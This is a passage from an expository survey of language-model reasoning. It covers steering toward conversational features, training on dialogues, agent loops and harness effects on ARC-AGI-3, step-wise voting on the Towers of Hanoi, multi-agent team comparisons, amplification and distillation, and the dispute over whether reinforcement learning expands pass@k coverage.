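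The researchers then steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, on 16 problems each. The conversational features led by 4.2 points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.8. This suggests the effect is not unique to one hand-picked feature, but the lead is small next to a gain of 27.7 points. Also, only the conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences. Steering at that point may influence what the model does next, whether or not the feature relates to conversation.

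Steering can also change features of the text that nobody meant to change. In one example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a Qwen model before steering rejected a rosy claim about AI and listed specific risks. Afterward, it endorsed the claim and gave hardly any reasons.

In Countdown, steering the surprise feature added an average of 5.8 checks and 0.9 backtracks to each chain. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote one short paragraph and used numbers it had not been given, such as 2.5. With steering, it began "Okay, so I have this problem", tried many combinations, found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) and checked the result. The extra attempts, rather than the voices, could explain the better score. Countdown solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so each extra attempt is another chance to succeed, as in repeated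 sampling with a checker.

The researchers controlled for length when they compared behaviours, but not when they measured the rise from 27.1% to 54.8%. Steering may just have switched the model from short answers to the long style it had learned from DeepSeek-R1, much as the opening "Okay" did for Olmo.

Kim and colleagues answer this with a statistical model in which less than a quarter of the gain comes through checking, backtracking and two other problem-solving habits, and the rest is a direct effect of steering. But that direct effect also includes anything the counts of these habits miss, such as how many different combinations the model tried. *A closer look* points out that the experiment cannot rule out an unknown internal process that produces both the conversational style and the better reasoning.

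### Training on dialogues and monologues

The training experiments used base models with 3 billion parameters. In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model only for correct answers and formatting. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, while questions and conflicts became more frequent in its reasoning. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined. In the reasoning at step 120, Gemini identified two personas who called themselves "we".

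The pronoun "we" is weak evidence of several voices, since single authors routinely use it in mathematics. A lone solver could also have written the second persona's comments, such as "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem".

In the second experiment, some copies of the base models first learned from 500 dialogues, in which two to four personas solved a problem together. Other copies learned from one speaker's solutions to the same problems. All of them then had the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, with these accuracies in per cent:

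| Base model | Training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | 18 |

*A closer look* puts the score of a Qwen model without any such preparation at 6% at step 40. Preparation with monologues had therefore raised the score by 22 points at that step, and preparation with dialogues by 32. The two prepared Qwen models later reached almost the same accuracy, but a gap remained between the Llama models.

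*A closer look* considers this perhaps the strongest evidence in the paper, on the grounds that the two sets of examples differ only in format. But the examples in the paper also differ in content. One problem reduces to finding pairs of numbers that multiply to 14 and share no common factor. The monologue lists (1, 14) and (2, 7), accepts both and finishes. In the dialogue, the first persona wrongly discards (2, 7), and the second notices the mistake. The prompt that produced the dialogues also included a note that disagreement can be helpful, whereas the monologue prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning. So the dialogues may have taught the models to catch errors, which is useful in a game where most first attempts fail.

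Dialogues helped the Llama models most, and for these models the researchers merged the personas' contributions into a single block of reasoning. The gain therefore did not require a separate block for each speaker.

Models prepared with Countdown dialogues also learned more quickly to spot false political claims. They were compared only with models that had no preparation, so monologues might have helped as much. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML likewise claims only that dialogues speed up learning compared with base models. The original abstract also claimed an advantage over monologues.

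### Verification in conversational words

A simpler explanation fits most of these results. The models become more accurate by trying alternatives and checking them, and they use conversational words like "wait" and "actually" because people write those words when they correct themselves. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers would then produce more checking, and a judge that treats checking as a sign of a new voice would report more voices.

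Conversational wording doesn't always help. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B in a different way on logic puzzles. The steered model used fewer conversational fillers, and it used words like "think" and "assume" 16.7% less often. Chains that had led to wrong answers became about ten steps shorter. In one example, ordinary reasoning got stuck in a loop of self-checking and ended with a wrong answer, while the steered chain reached the right one by deduction in a few steps. Such puzzles may need less trial and error than Countdown, so habits that help with one could hinder the other.

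Four sets of training examples could show whether the benefit comes from having several speakers or from correcting mistakes. All four would cover the same problems at the same length, but they would have one speaker or several, with or without a corrected mistake. Kim and colleagues compared single speakers, at least some of whom made no mistakes, with groups that sometimes corrected a mistake. If a model learns as much from a single speaker who writes "No, 2 and 7 share no factor, so that pair stays" as it does from a dialogue, the extra speakers add nothing.

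The steering result needs a control for the number of attempts. A program could make the unsteered model continue after each failure by adding the neutral words "Next attempt", until its chain is as long as the steered one. If the unsteered model's accuracy also reaches about 55%, the extra attempts are enough to explain the gain.

Voices could still help in a way these two tests would not isolate. People often criticise others more readily than themselves, and a network trained on their writing may have learned this pattern. An experimenter could put a wrong step into a chain, attribute it either to the current speaker or to somebody else, and measure how likely the network is to correct it. If the network is more likely to correct the step when it is attributed to somebody else, then portraying a second person helps it correct errors.

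No one seems to have published an independent replication of the steering or training experiments yet. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up essay that presents the study as its authors' own work, nevertheless says that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. This goes beyond the evidence, because the interventions used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and none of them changed DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, the models whose advantage they are supposed to explain.

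Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), concluding that models have to simulate a world, including other perspectives or minds, to solve hard problems. If reasoning training built up such representations, one might expect it to help with questions about what other people believe. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models generally do no better on these questions than their conventional counterparts. Clark could still be right, because a model could simulate an argument well and still be poor at inferring beliefs.

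### One speaker or several

The training dialogues clearly portray several characters. They introduce a mathematician and an engineer, then give each of them lines, as a play does. DeepSeek-R1's chains contain no such introductions. They read like one speaker having second thoughts, as when a person doing a sum mutters "no, that's wrong".

The network processes dialogue and monologue in the same way, and a thousand tokens add the same serial depth in either format. The voices in a chain are less independent than the members of a panel, because any mistake the first voice makes is already in the context when the model writes the second.

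It would be useful to treat the voices as separate characters if each had lasting traits beyond its current task. For example, the verifier in DeepSeek-R1's chemistry chain might keep making one kind of error, while the voice that recalls reactions keeps making another. Gemini's profiles cannot show this, because Gemini saw the whole chain and defined the voices partly by what each passage does. A fairer test would be to profile the voices from the first half of a chain and measure whether these profiles predict the second half better than plain labels such as "calculating" and "checking".

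Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the chains are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They point out that thinkers such as Mikhail Bakhtin and George Herbert Mead regarded human thought as an internalised conversation. On that view, a single character can contain several voices. Until someone finds lasting differences between the voices in DeepSeek-R1's chains, the chains are best described as the work of one character that has learned to question its own steps.

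## Agents that act over many steps with tools and memory

When a model without tools writes "wait, let me check", it can check its work only against what the network computes from the text. An agent can also run a test or look something up. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, a program that passes on the model's commands and adds the results to the text. The rollout can continue for hours, with one character searching, writing code and changing files.

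### The loop

An agent that has to fix a bug repeats five steps:

1. Read: the scaffold gives the model the task, the recent history and any saved notes.
2. Reason: the model writes a chain of thought about what to do next.
3. Act: the model writes a command, for example to run the software's tests.
4. Observe: the computer runs the command, and the scaffold adds the output to the text.
5. Store: the scaffold keeps the command and its output in the history, and the model may save a note to a file.

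Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

α_t = π(h_t),  o_t = E(α_t),  h_(t+1) = h_t ⊕ (α_t, o_t).

Here h_t is the history at step t, π is the model's way of choosing an action α_t, E is the environment that returns the observation o_t, and ⊕ appends both to the history. If the history gets too long for the model, the scaffold has to shorten it.

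They also define how much a task depends on this loop. Let R_loop be the best average score that an agent can reach by interacting, and R_pass the best that any single forward pass can reach. A task counts as agentic if

(R_loop − R_pass) / R_loop > δ

for some threshold δ. With scores of 60 and 15, the left side is 0.75. Taken alone, this formula would also count a long list of cup shuffles as agentic, although a written chain of thought can solve it without any actions. But Kim and colleagues also require that the task hide important facts that the agent can get only by acting, which rules out the cups.

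### What actions add to a chain of thought

Saved notes let an agent continue after its history exceeds the model's maximum input. Tools let it compute exactly, so it can use an interpreter to multiply 347 by 86, or numbers with a thousand digits, without arithmetic errors.

An agent can also build its own tools. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one experiment in which Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program that found routes, then added others for combat and for patrols that moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

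In principle, a long enough chain of thought could replace both the notes and the calculations, but it cannot supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theorem that agents with the same material cannot inform one another explicitly assumes that no outside source answers them, and a search breaks this assumption. The three models that wrongly denied that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* might have corrected themselves after one more query.

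Outside feedback, such as a failed software test, can also expose an error that a whole panel shares. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 contest in abstract puzzles, calls the refinement loop that year's defining theme. In such a loop, a system uses feedback to repeatedly improve a program for one puzzle.

### A language model as the processor of a computer

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a language model with an external memory can carry out any computation that a computer can. A model that reads at most a few thousand tokens and always picks the most probable next one is formally a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states, because it can receive only finitely many inputs. An unlimited memory that it can read and write removes this restriction.

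His scaffold fetches a prompt from a memory location called "op", inserts stored values into the prompt and sends it to the model. It then searches the reply for assignments such as i = "1", stores them and fetches the next prompt. The computation ends when "op" contains the word "halt".

Schuurmans used this cycle to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine given the right description on its tape. His machine has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then switches to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. A prompt expresses this rule as an if-then statement, and the model only has to determine which case applies. There are 29 cases. Schuurmans ran each of them on Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with randomness turned off, and got the right reply every time. Since every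 longer computation consists of these 29 cases, the whole simulation is correct.

The proof shows very little about useful ability. A table with 29 entries could replace the model, while the memory supplies unlimited storage and the user has to supply the program. The processor in a washing machine is universal in the same sense, given unlimited memory. Universality guarantees that a program exists for any computation, but not that the model can find it.

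Even the lookups were fragile, since Schuurmans did not succeed with every model he tried and could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" prompts. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a model can do without the external memory if its chain of thought can grow without limit, because the text then serves as the memory.

### How errors add up

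If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then a task of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. At p = 99.9%, a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Small improvements in p make much longer tasks possible. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9%, that length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931.

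Errors in real tasks are often less damaging, because an agent can notice and repair them. If tests catch nine out of ten errors and the agent repairs those, a reliability of 99.9% per step becomes 99.99%, and a thousand-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

Where no test exists, a vote can correct errors, but it has to happen at every step. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a run of a million steps has about a 1 in 10^4365 chance of being entirely right. No realistic number of runs would include a correct one, so voting among finished runs is useless. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sample answers to each step until one answer leads every other by k votes, and only then does the system go on to the next step.

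Suppose that the right answer, with probability p, competes with one wrong answer. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes exchanged, in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, and the mirror image k more wrong votes than right ones. The original is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely, and these are also the odds that the right answer wins the vote. For s steps, the probability that every vote is right is

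P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p = 99% and k = 3, the odds are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. A million steps then contain about one error on average, and P is 36%. With k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and P is 99%. The average number of votes per step rises only from about 3.1 to 4.1. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

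This calculation assumes that every step is equally easy and that errors are independent, but errors in samples from one model often aren't independent. Suppose that on one step in the million, the right answer has a probability of only 40%. With k = 4, the right answer wins the vote on that step 16% of the time, and the chance of completing the whole task falls from 99% to 16%. Requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further.

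### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments they cite, reasoning models from 2025 usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

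The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system accepted a move only once it led by three votes, so it needed at least three million replies. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

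Ordinary code helped by discarding any reply that exceeded 750 tokens, had the wrong format, or described a position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misapplied a rule early on and then argued in circles until it reached the token limit.

One step needed 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in both printed examples of wrong replies, the model took the first disk listed to be the top one and proposed the same illegal move. The two replies gave different resulting positions. Because the system counted a move and its resulting position as one answer, it split the votes for this move between two candidates.

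The researchers divided the task into single moves themselves and put a complete strategy in the prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move with another disk. A program of a few lines can follow this rule without mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code could solve the puzzle, but they excluded tools to test whether a model can carry out clear instructions for a very long time. The experiment is good evidence that it can. It provides less evidence about whether a model can plan a long task, although models usually suggest this strategy when the prompt leaves it out.

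In a preliminary experiment, the model also had to work out how to break up the task. Some copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two smaller problems, and others voted on the proposals and solutions. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But school textbooks explain how to split up a multiplication. For most real projects, nobody knows how to divide the work into steps that are all easy enough for voting to work.

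The researchers call their system a demonstration of "multi-agent advantage", but it has no panel of experts, and they deliberately avoided giving the agents human roles. All the agents use the same weights and instructions and differ only in the step they receive. The gain comes from short prompts, repeated sampling and a reliable record of the disks' positions, none of which requires a persona.

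### One model in two harnesses

How much an agent achieves depends heavily on what its scaffold lets it remember. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover the rules and goal of each game by acting. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses.

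The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning state between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The table shows Astra's scores on the benchmark's semi-private games at each reasoning effort setting, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

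| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

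Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better run cost less. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation two months earlier, based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in recommending its own interface, but ARC Prize's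 tests of Astra later showed an even larger gap.

This explanation may be incomplete. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the gain at that setting may come from how the adapter manages the history. Neither organisation published separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

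Comparisons between models are meaningful only within one harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Whether the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores should be credited to the model or the harness depends on what "the model" includes.

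### One agent or a team

A scaffold can also divide an agentic task among several agents. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in the study that supplied the formula for the loop. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in an independent team work alone, and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. The members of a decentralised team debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between members.

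The table gives average success rates in per cent, with the best kind of team for each task. The last two columns show how much the best and worst teams differed from the single agent, relative to its score.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
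| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The results depend mainly on whether the parts of a task can proceed in parallel. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the object. A centralised team split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the object, although only the crafting job was necessary.

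Kim and colleagues also gave teams and single agents the same total limit on iterations, so each team member could take fewer steps in a row than a single agent could. This matters little for financial research but a lot for a plan whose steps must be done in order.

In finance, independent teams, whose members never communicated, improved on the single agent by 57%, so discussion does not account for most of the large gain there. Extra computation may also explain part of the gain. Even with iterations limited, teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, by the study's estimate.

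Some of the study's general rules are less secure than these averages. Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. But decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and the threshold calculation uses a coefficient that is not statistically different from zero. They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

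They also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the properties of the task, the language model and the team. It explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results, while a simpler version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full version picked the best design in 87% of the held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the rate may be lower for a new kind of task. The small differences on command-line tasks and software bugs could be due to chance, because each combination of language model and team attempted only 20 problems.

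None of the six benchmarks included a user who takes part in the task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tests such rules with agents that serve users and concludes that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design".

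## Training the gains back into the weights

Votes, debates and long chains of thought need extra passes for every question. A developer can instead run such a process once, collect its answers and train the network to give them directly. The improved network is a better component for the same process, so the developer can repeat the cycle.

### Amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this cycle for tasks too hard for people to demonstrate or judge. It involves a person, H, and several copies of a network, X:

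1. H splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to the copies of X.
2. H combines their replies into an answer to the hard question.
3. X trains to predict that answer from the question alone.

The first two steps are amplification and the third is distillation. X begins with random answers, so at first it learns only what H can answer without help. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer these next.

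The experiments used five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of H. In one task, the network was given a shuffle σ of 64 items and had to predict where item x ends up after up to 64 repetitions. One can split a question about 16 repetitions into two questions about 8, the second starting where the first ends. The trained network answered without sub-questions. It learned almost as fast as a network trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation.

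Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained network generally won't follow the steps that produced its training data. They also acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks this way.

### Tree search in AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* treats AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, as a proof of concept for the cycle. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program only the rules and a network with random weights. In one pass, the network computes a probability p_a for each possible move a and a value v that predicts the winner.

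Amplification is a tree search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the search updates its averages. The program then chooses its move with probabilities π_a, which are based on the counts N(a).

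Suppose that the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds a strong reply to A and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. If π is simply the share of simulations, B gets 75%, and training raises the network's probability for B towards that figure. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²,

where z is +1 or −1 depending on who won the game, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

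After 40 days of training, a larger network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the most probable move after a single pass, and 5,185 when it used search. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Distillation had improved the network's single-pass play from random to strong, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

The cycle worked in Go because the rules determine who won. If the search misjudges a position, the result of the game eventually corrects the value v. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game even when both players make bad moves. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, where the only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the parts.

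Without such a record, the cycle can reinforce mistakes. If a model gets a two-option question right only 30% of the time, a large vote will nearly always pick the wrong answer. A developer who trains the model on the winning answers teaches it these errors, and further rounds of voting cannot repair them. With an answer key, the developer could instead train the model on the 30% of answers that were right.

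### Language models that train on their own reasoning

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a cycle of this kind for language models. The model writes chains of thought for questions with known answers, a program keeps the chains that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, also learns from the failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made it central. A program gives each rollout a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model samples a group of rollouts for one question, and each rollout i gets the score

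A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. This doesn't happen in Go self-play, because one side always wins.

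Both methods train the network to write better chains. A single pass gets better at choosing the next step, as AlphaGo Zero's network got better at choosing moves, but the intermediate results still pass through the text. Training may even make the network write more, since the replies of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained directly from a base model, grew longer during training.

To move the whole computation into the pass, a developer has to delete the chain and train on the question and the final answer alone. Christiano and colleagues trained this way in their shuffling task. Combining 64 repetitions in pairs takes only six rounds, and a network of moderate depth has enough layers for that. Distillation fails when training doesn't find suitable weights, or when the network has too few layers for the computation, which no amount of training can fix. The small transformers that Li and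 colleagues trained on answers to the five-cup problem stayed near chance for one or both of these reasons.

### Sharper or more able

In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only draws out what its base model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, or coverage. They reasoned that if training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve even in many attempts.

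The trained models did better with one sample, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back as a test.

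| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | Test problems, 1 sample | Test problems, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The gains came from problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. Of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

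Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's chains. They conclude that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths. The probability check covered only two problems, but the overlap in solved problems also supports their conclusion.

Their general claim is too strong for their data. Of the six training algorithms they compared, Reinforce++ produced a model that scored about half a point above the base model at 256 samples on all three problem sets. The table also suggests that overfitting contributed to the later decline. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's single-sample score rose 16.4 points on its training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems.

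By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues infer that it learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. This kind of distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's long chains of reasoning, so the student still has to write them out.

They suggest that RLVR differs from AlphaGo Zero because the space of possible texts is so large. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves and keep improving, but a language model can find rewards only by starting from what it learned in pretraining, because texts that stray far from this are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

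### Lucky guesses at large k

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both the right answer and valid reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of samples up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva.

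The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They acknowledge that it makes mistakes, although they ran it several times per chain and checked some difficult cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had read chains by hand too. Among the AIME problems that their base model rarely solved, they found a valid chain for five of the six they could judge. They also saw the base model catch up in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing thus explains some of the base models' success in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

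Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding answers alone favours valid reasoning, provided valid chains reach the right answer more often than invalid ones. If one chain in ten is valid, and valid chains are right 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%, the average reward is 0.27. Valid chains average 0.9, so training makes them more common. But the model has to produce some valid chains before training can reward them, so the theorem is compatible with the view that RLVR only draws out existing ability.

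### Longer training and harder problems

Other critics replied that the training had been too short or the problems too easy. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 30 and 23 problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) began with a stronger model, and on each version the trained model still solved more than ten problems that the starting model had failed in 128 attempts.

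A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of these problems. Both starting models had also trained on examples of long reasoning before the reinforcement learning. These results therefore show what RLVR can add to a model that already reasons at length, which may be more than it adds to a base model.

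Evidence on longer training is mixed too. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, but also a loss in pass@k. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mainly taught a model to format its answers. When the researchers restarted training at an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with lenient grading of the format. They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning. However, a gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the base model would have solved the same problems with more samples.

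### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The two curves still cross in some runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run with Qwen3-14B in which training raised accuracy with one sample by 2.1 points but lowered coverage at 64 samples from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, but one run on one kind of task is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

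*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the crossing as a redistribution of probability between questions rather than an absolute ceiling on ability. For example, suppose a base model solves half the questions 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.5%. Accuracy with one sample rises from 26% to 48%, while coverage at 256 samples falls from 99.7% to 86%. With 2,000 samples, both models would solve nearly everything, because training has made right answers to the harder half rarer without eliminating them.

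Such a loss is easy to explain if the model rarely produces a right answer to the hard questions during training. If it solves a question once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a right answer. Developers can respond by changing the goal of training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts methods that optimise single attempts to optimise the best of k attempts instead. If each attempt has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The slope of this function is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which for k = 64 is about 34 when p is 1% and almost zero when p is 50%. A small improvement on a rarely solved question therefore counts for far more than one on a question the model often gets right.

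Developers can also add guidance from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds the problems at the edge of a model's coverage, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both single-sample accuracy and coverage at 256 samples for models from three families. Because the teacher supplied some of the reasoning, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have expanded coverage.

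Work on scaffolds supports the view that models have much of the ability before this training. With large enough models, the scaffold in *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat the models' own trained "thinking mode" on arithmetic, programming and two kinds of task from cognitive psychology. It also beat self-consistency with the same number of calls.

A base model's rare successes may still be useless in practice. Without a checker to pick out the correct answers, a user of the base model gets about 10% rather than the 67.2% in the table. A higher success rate matters more when a task joins several problems. With a 10% chance of solving each problem, a model solves ten in a row once in ten billion attempts. With a 42.5% chance, it does so about once in 5,200. Training that only makes existing successes more frequent can thus bring a long task within practical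 reach, even though the base model could in principle have solved it.

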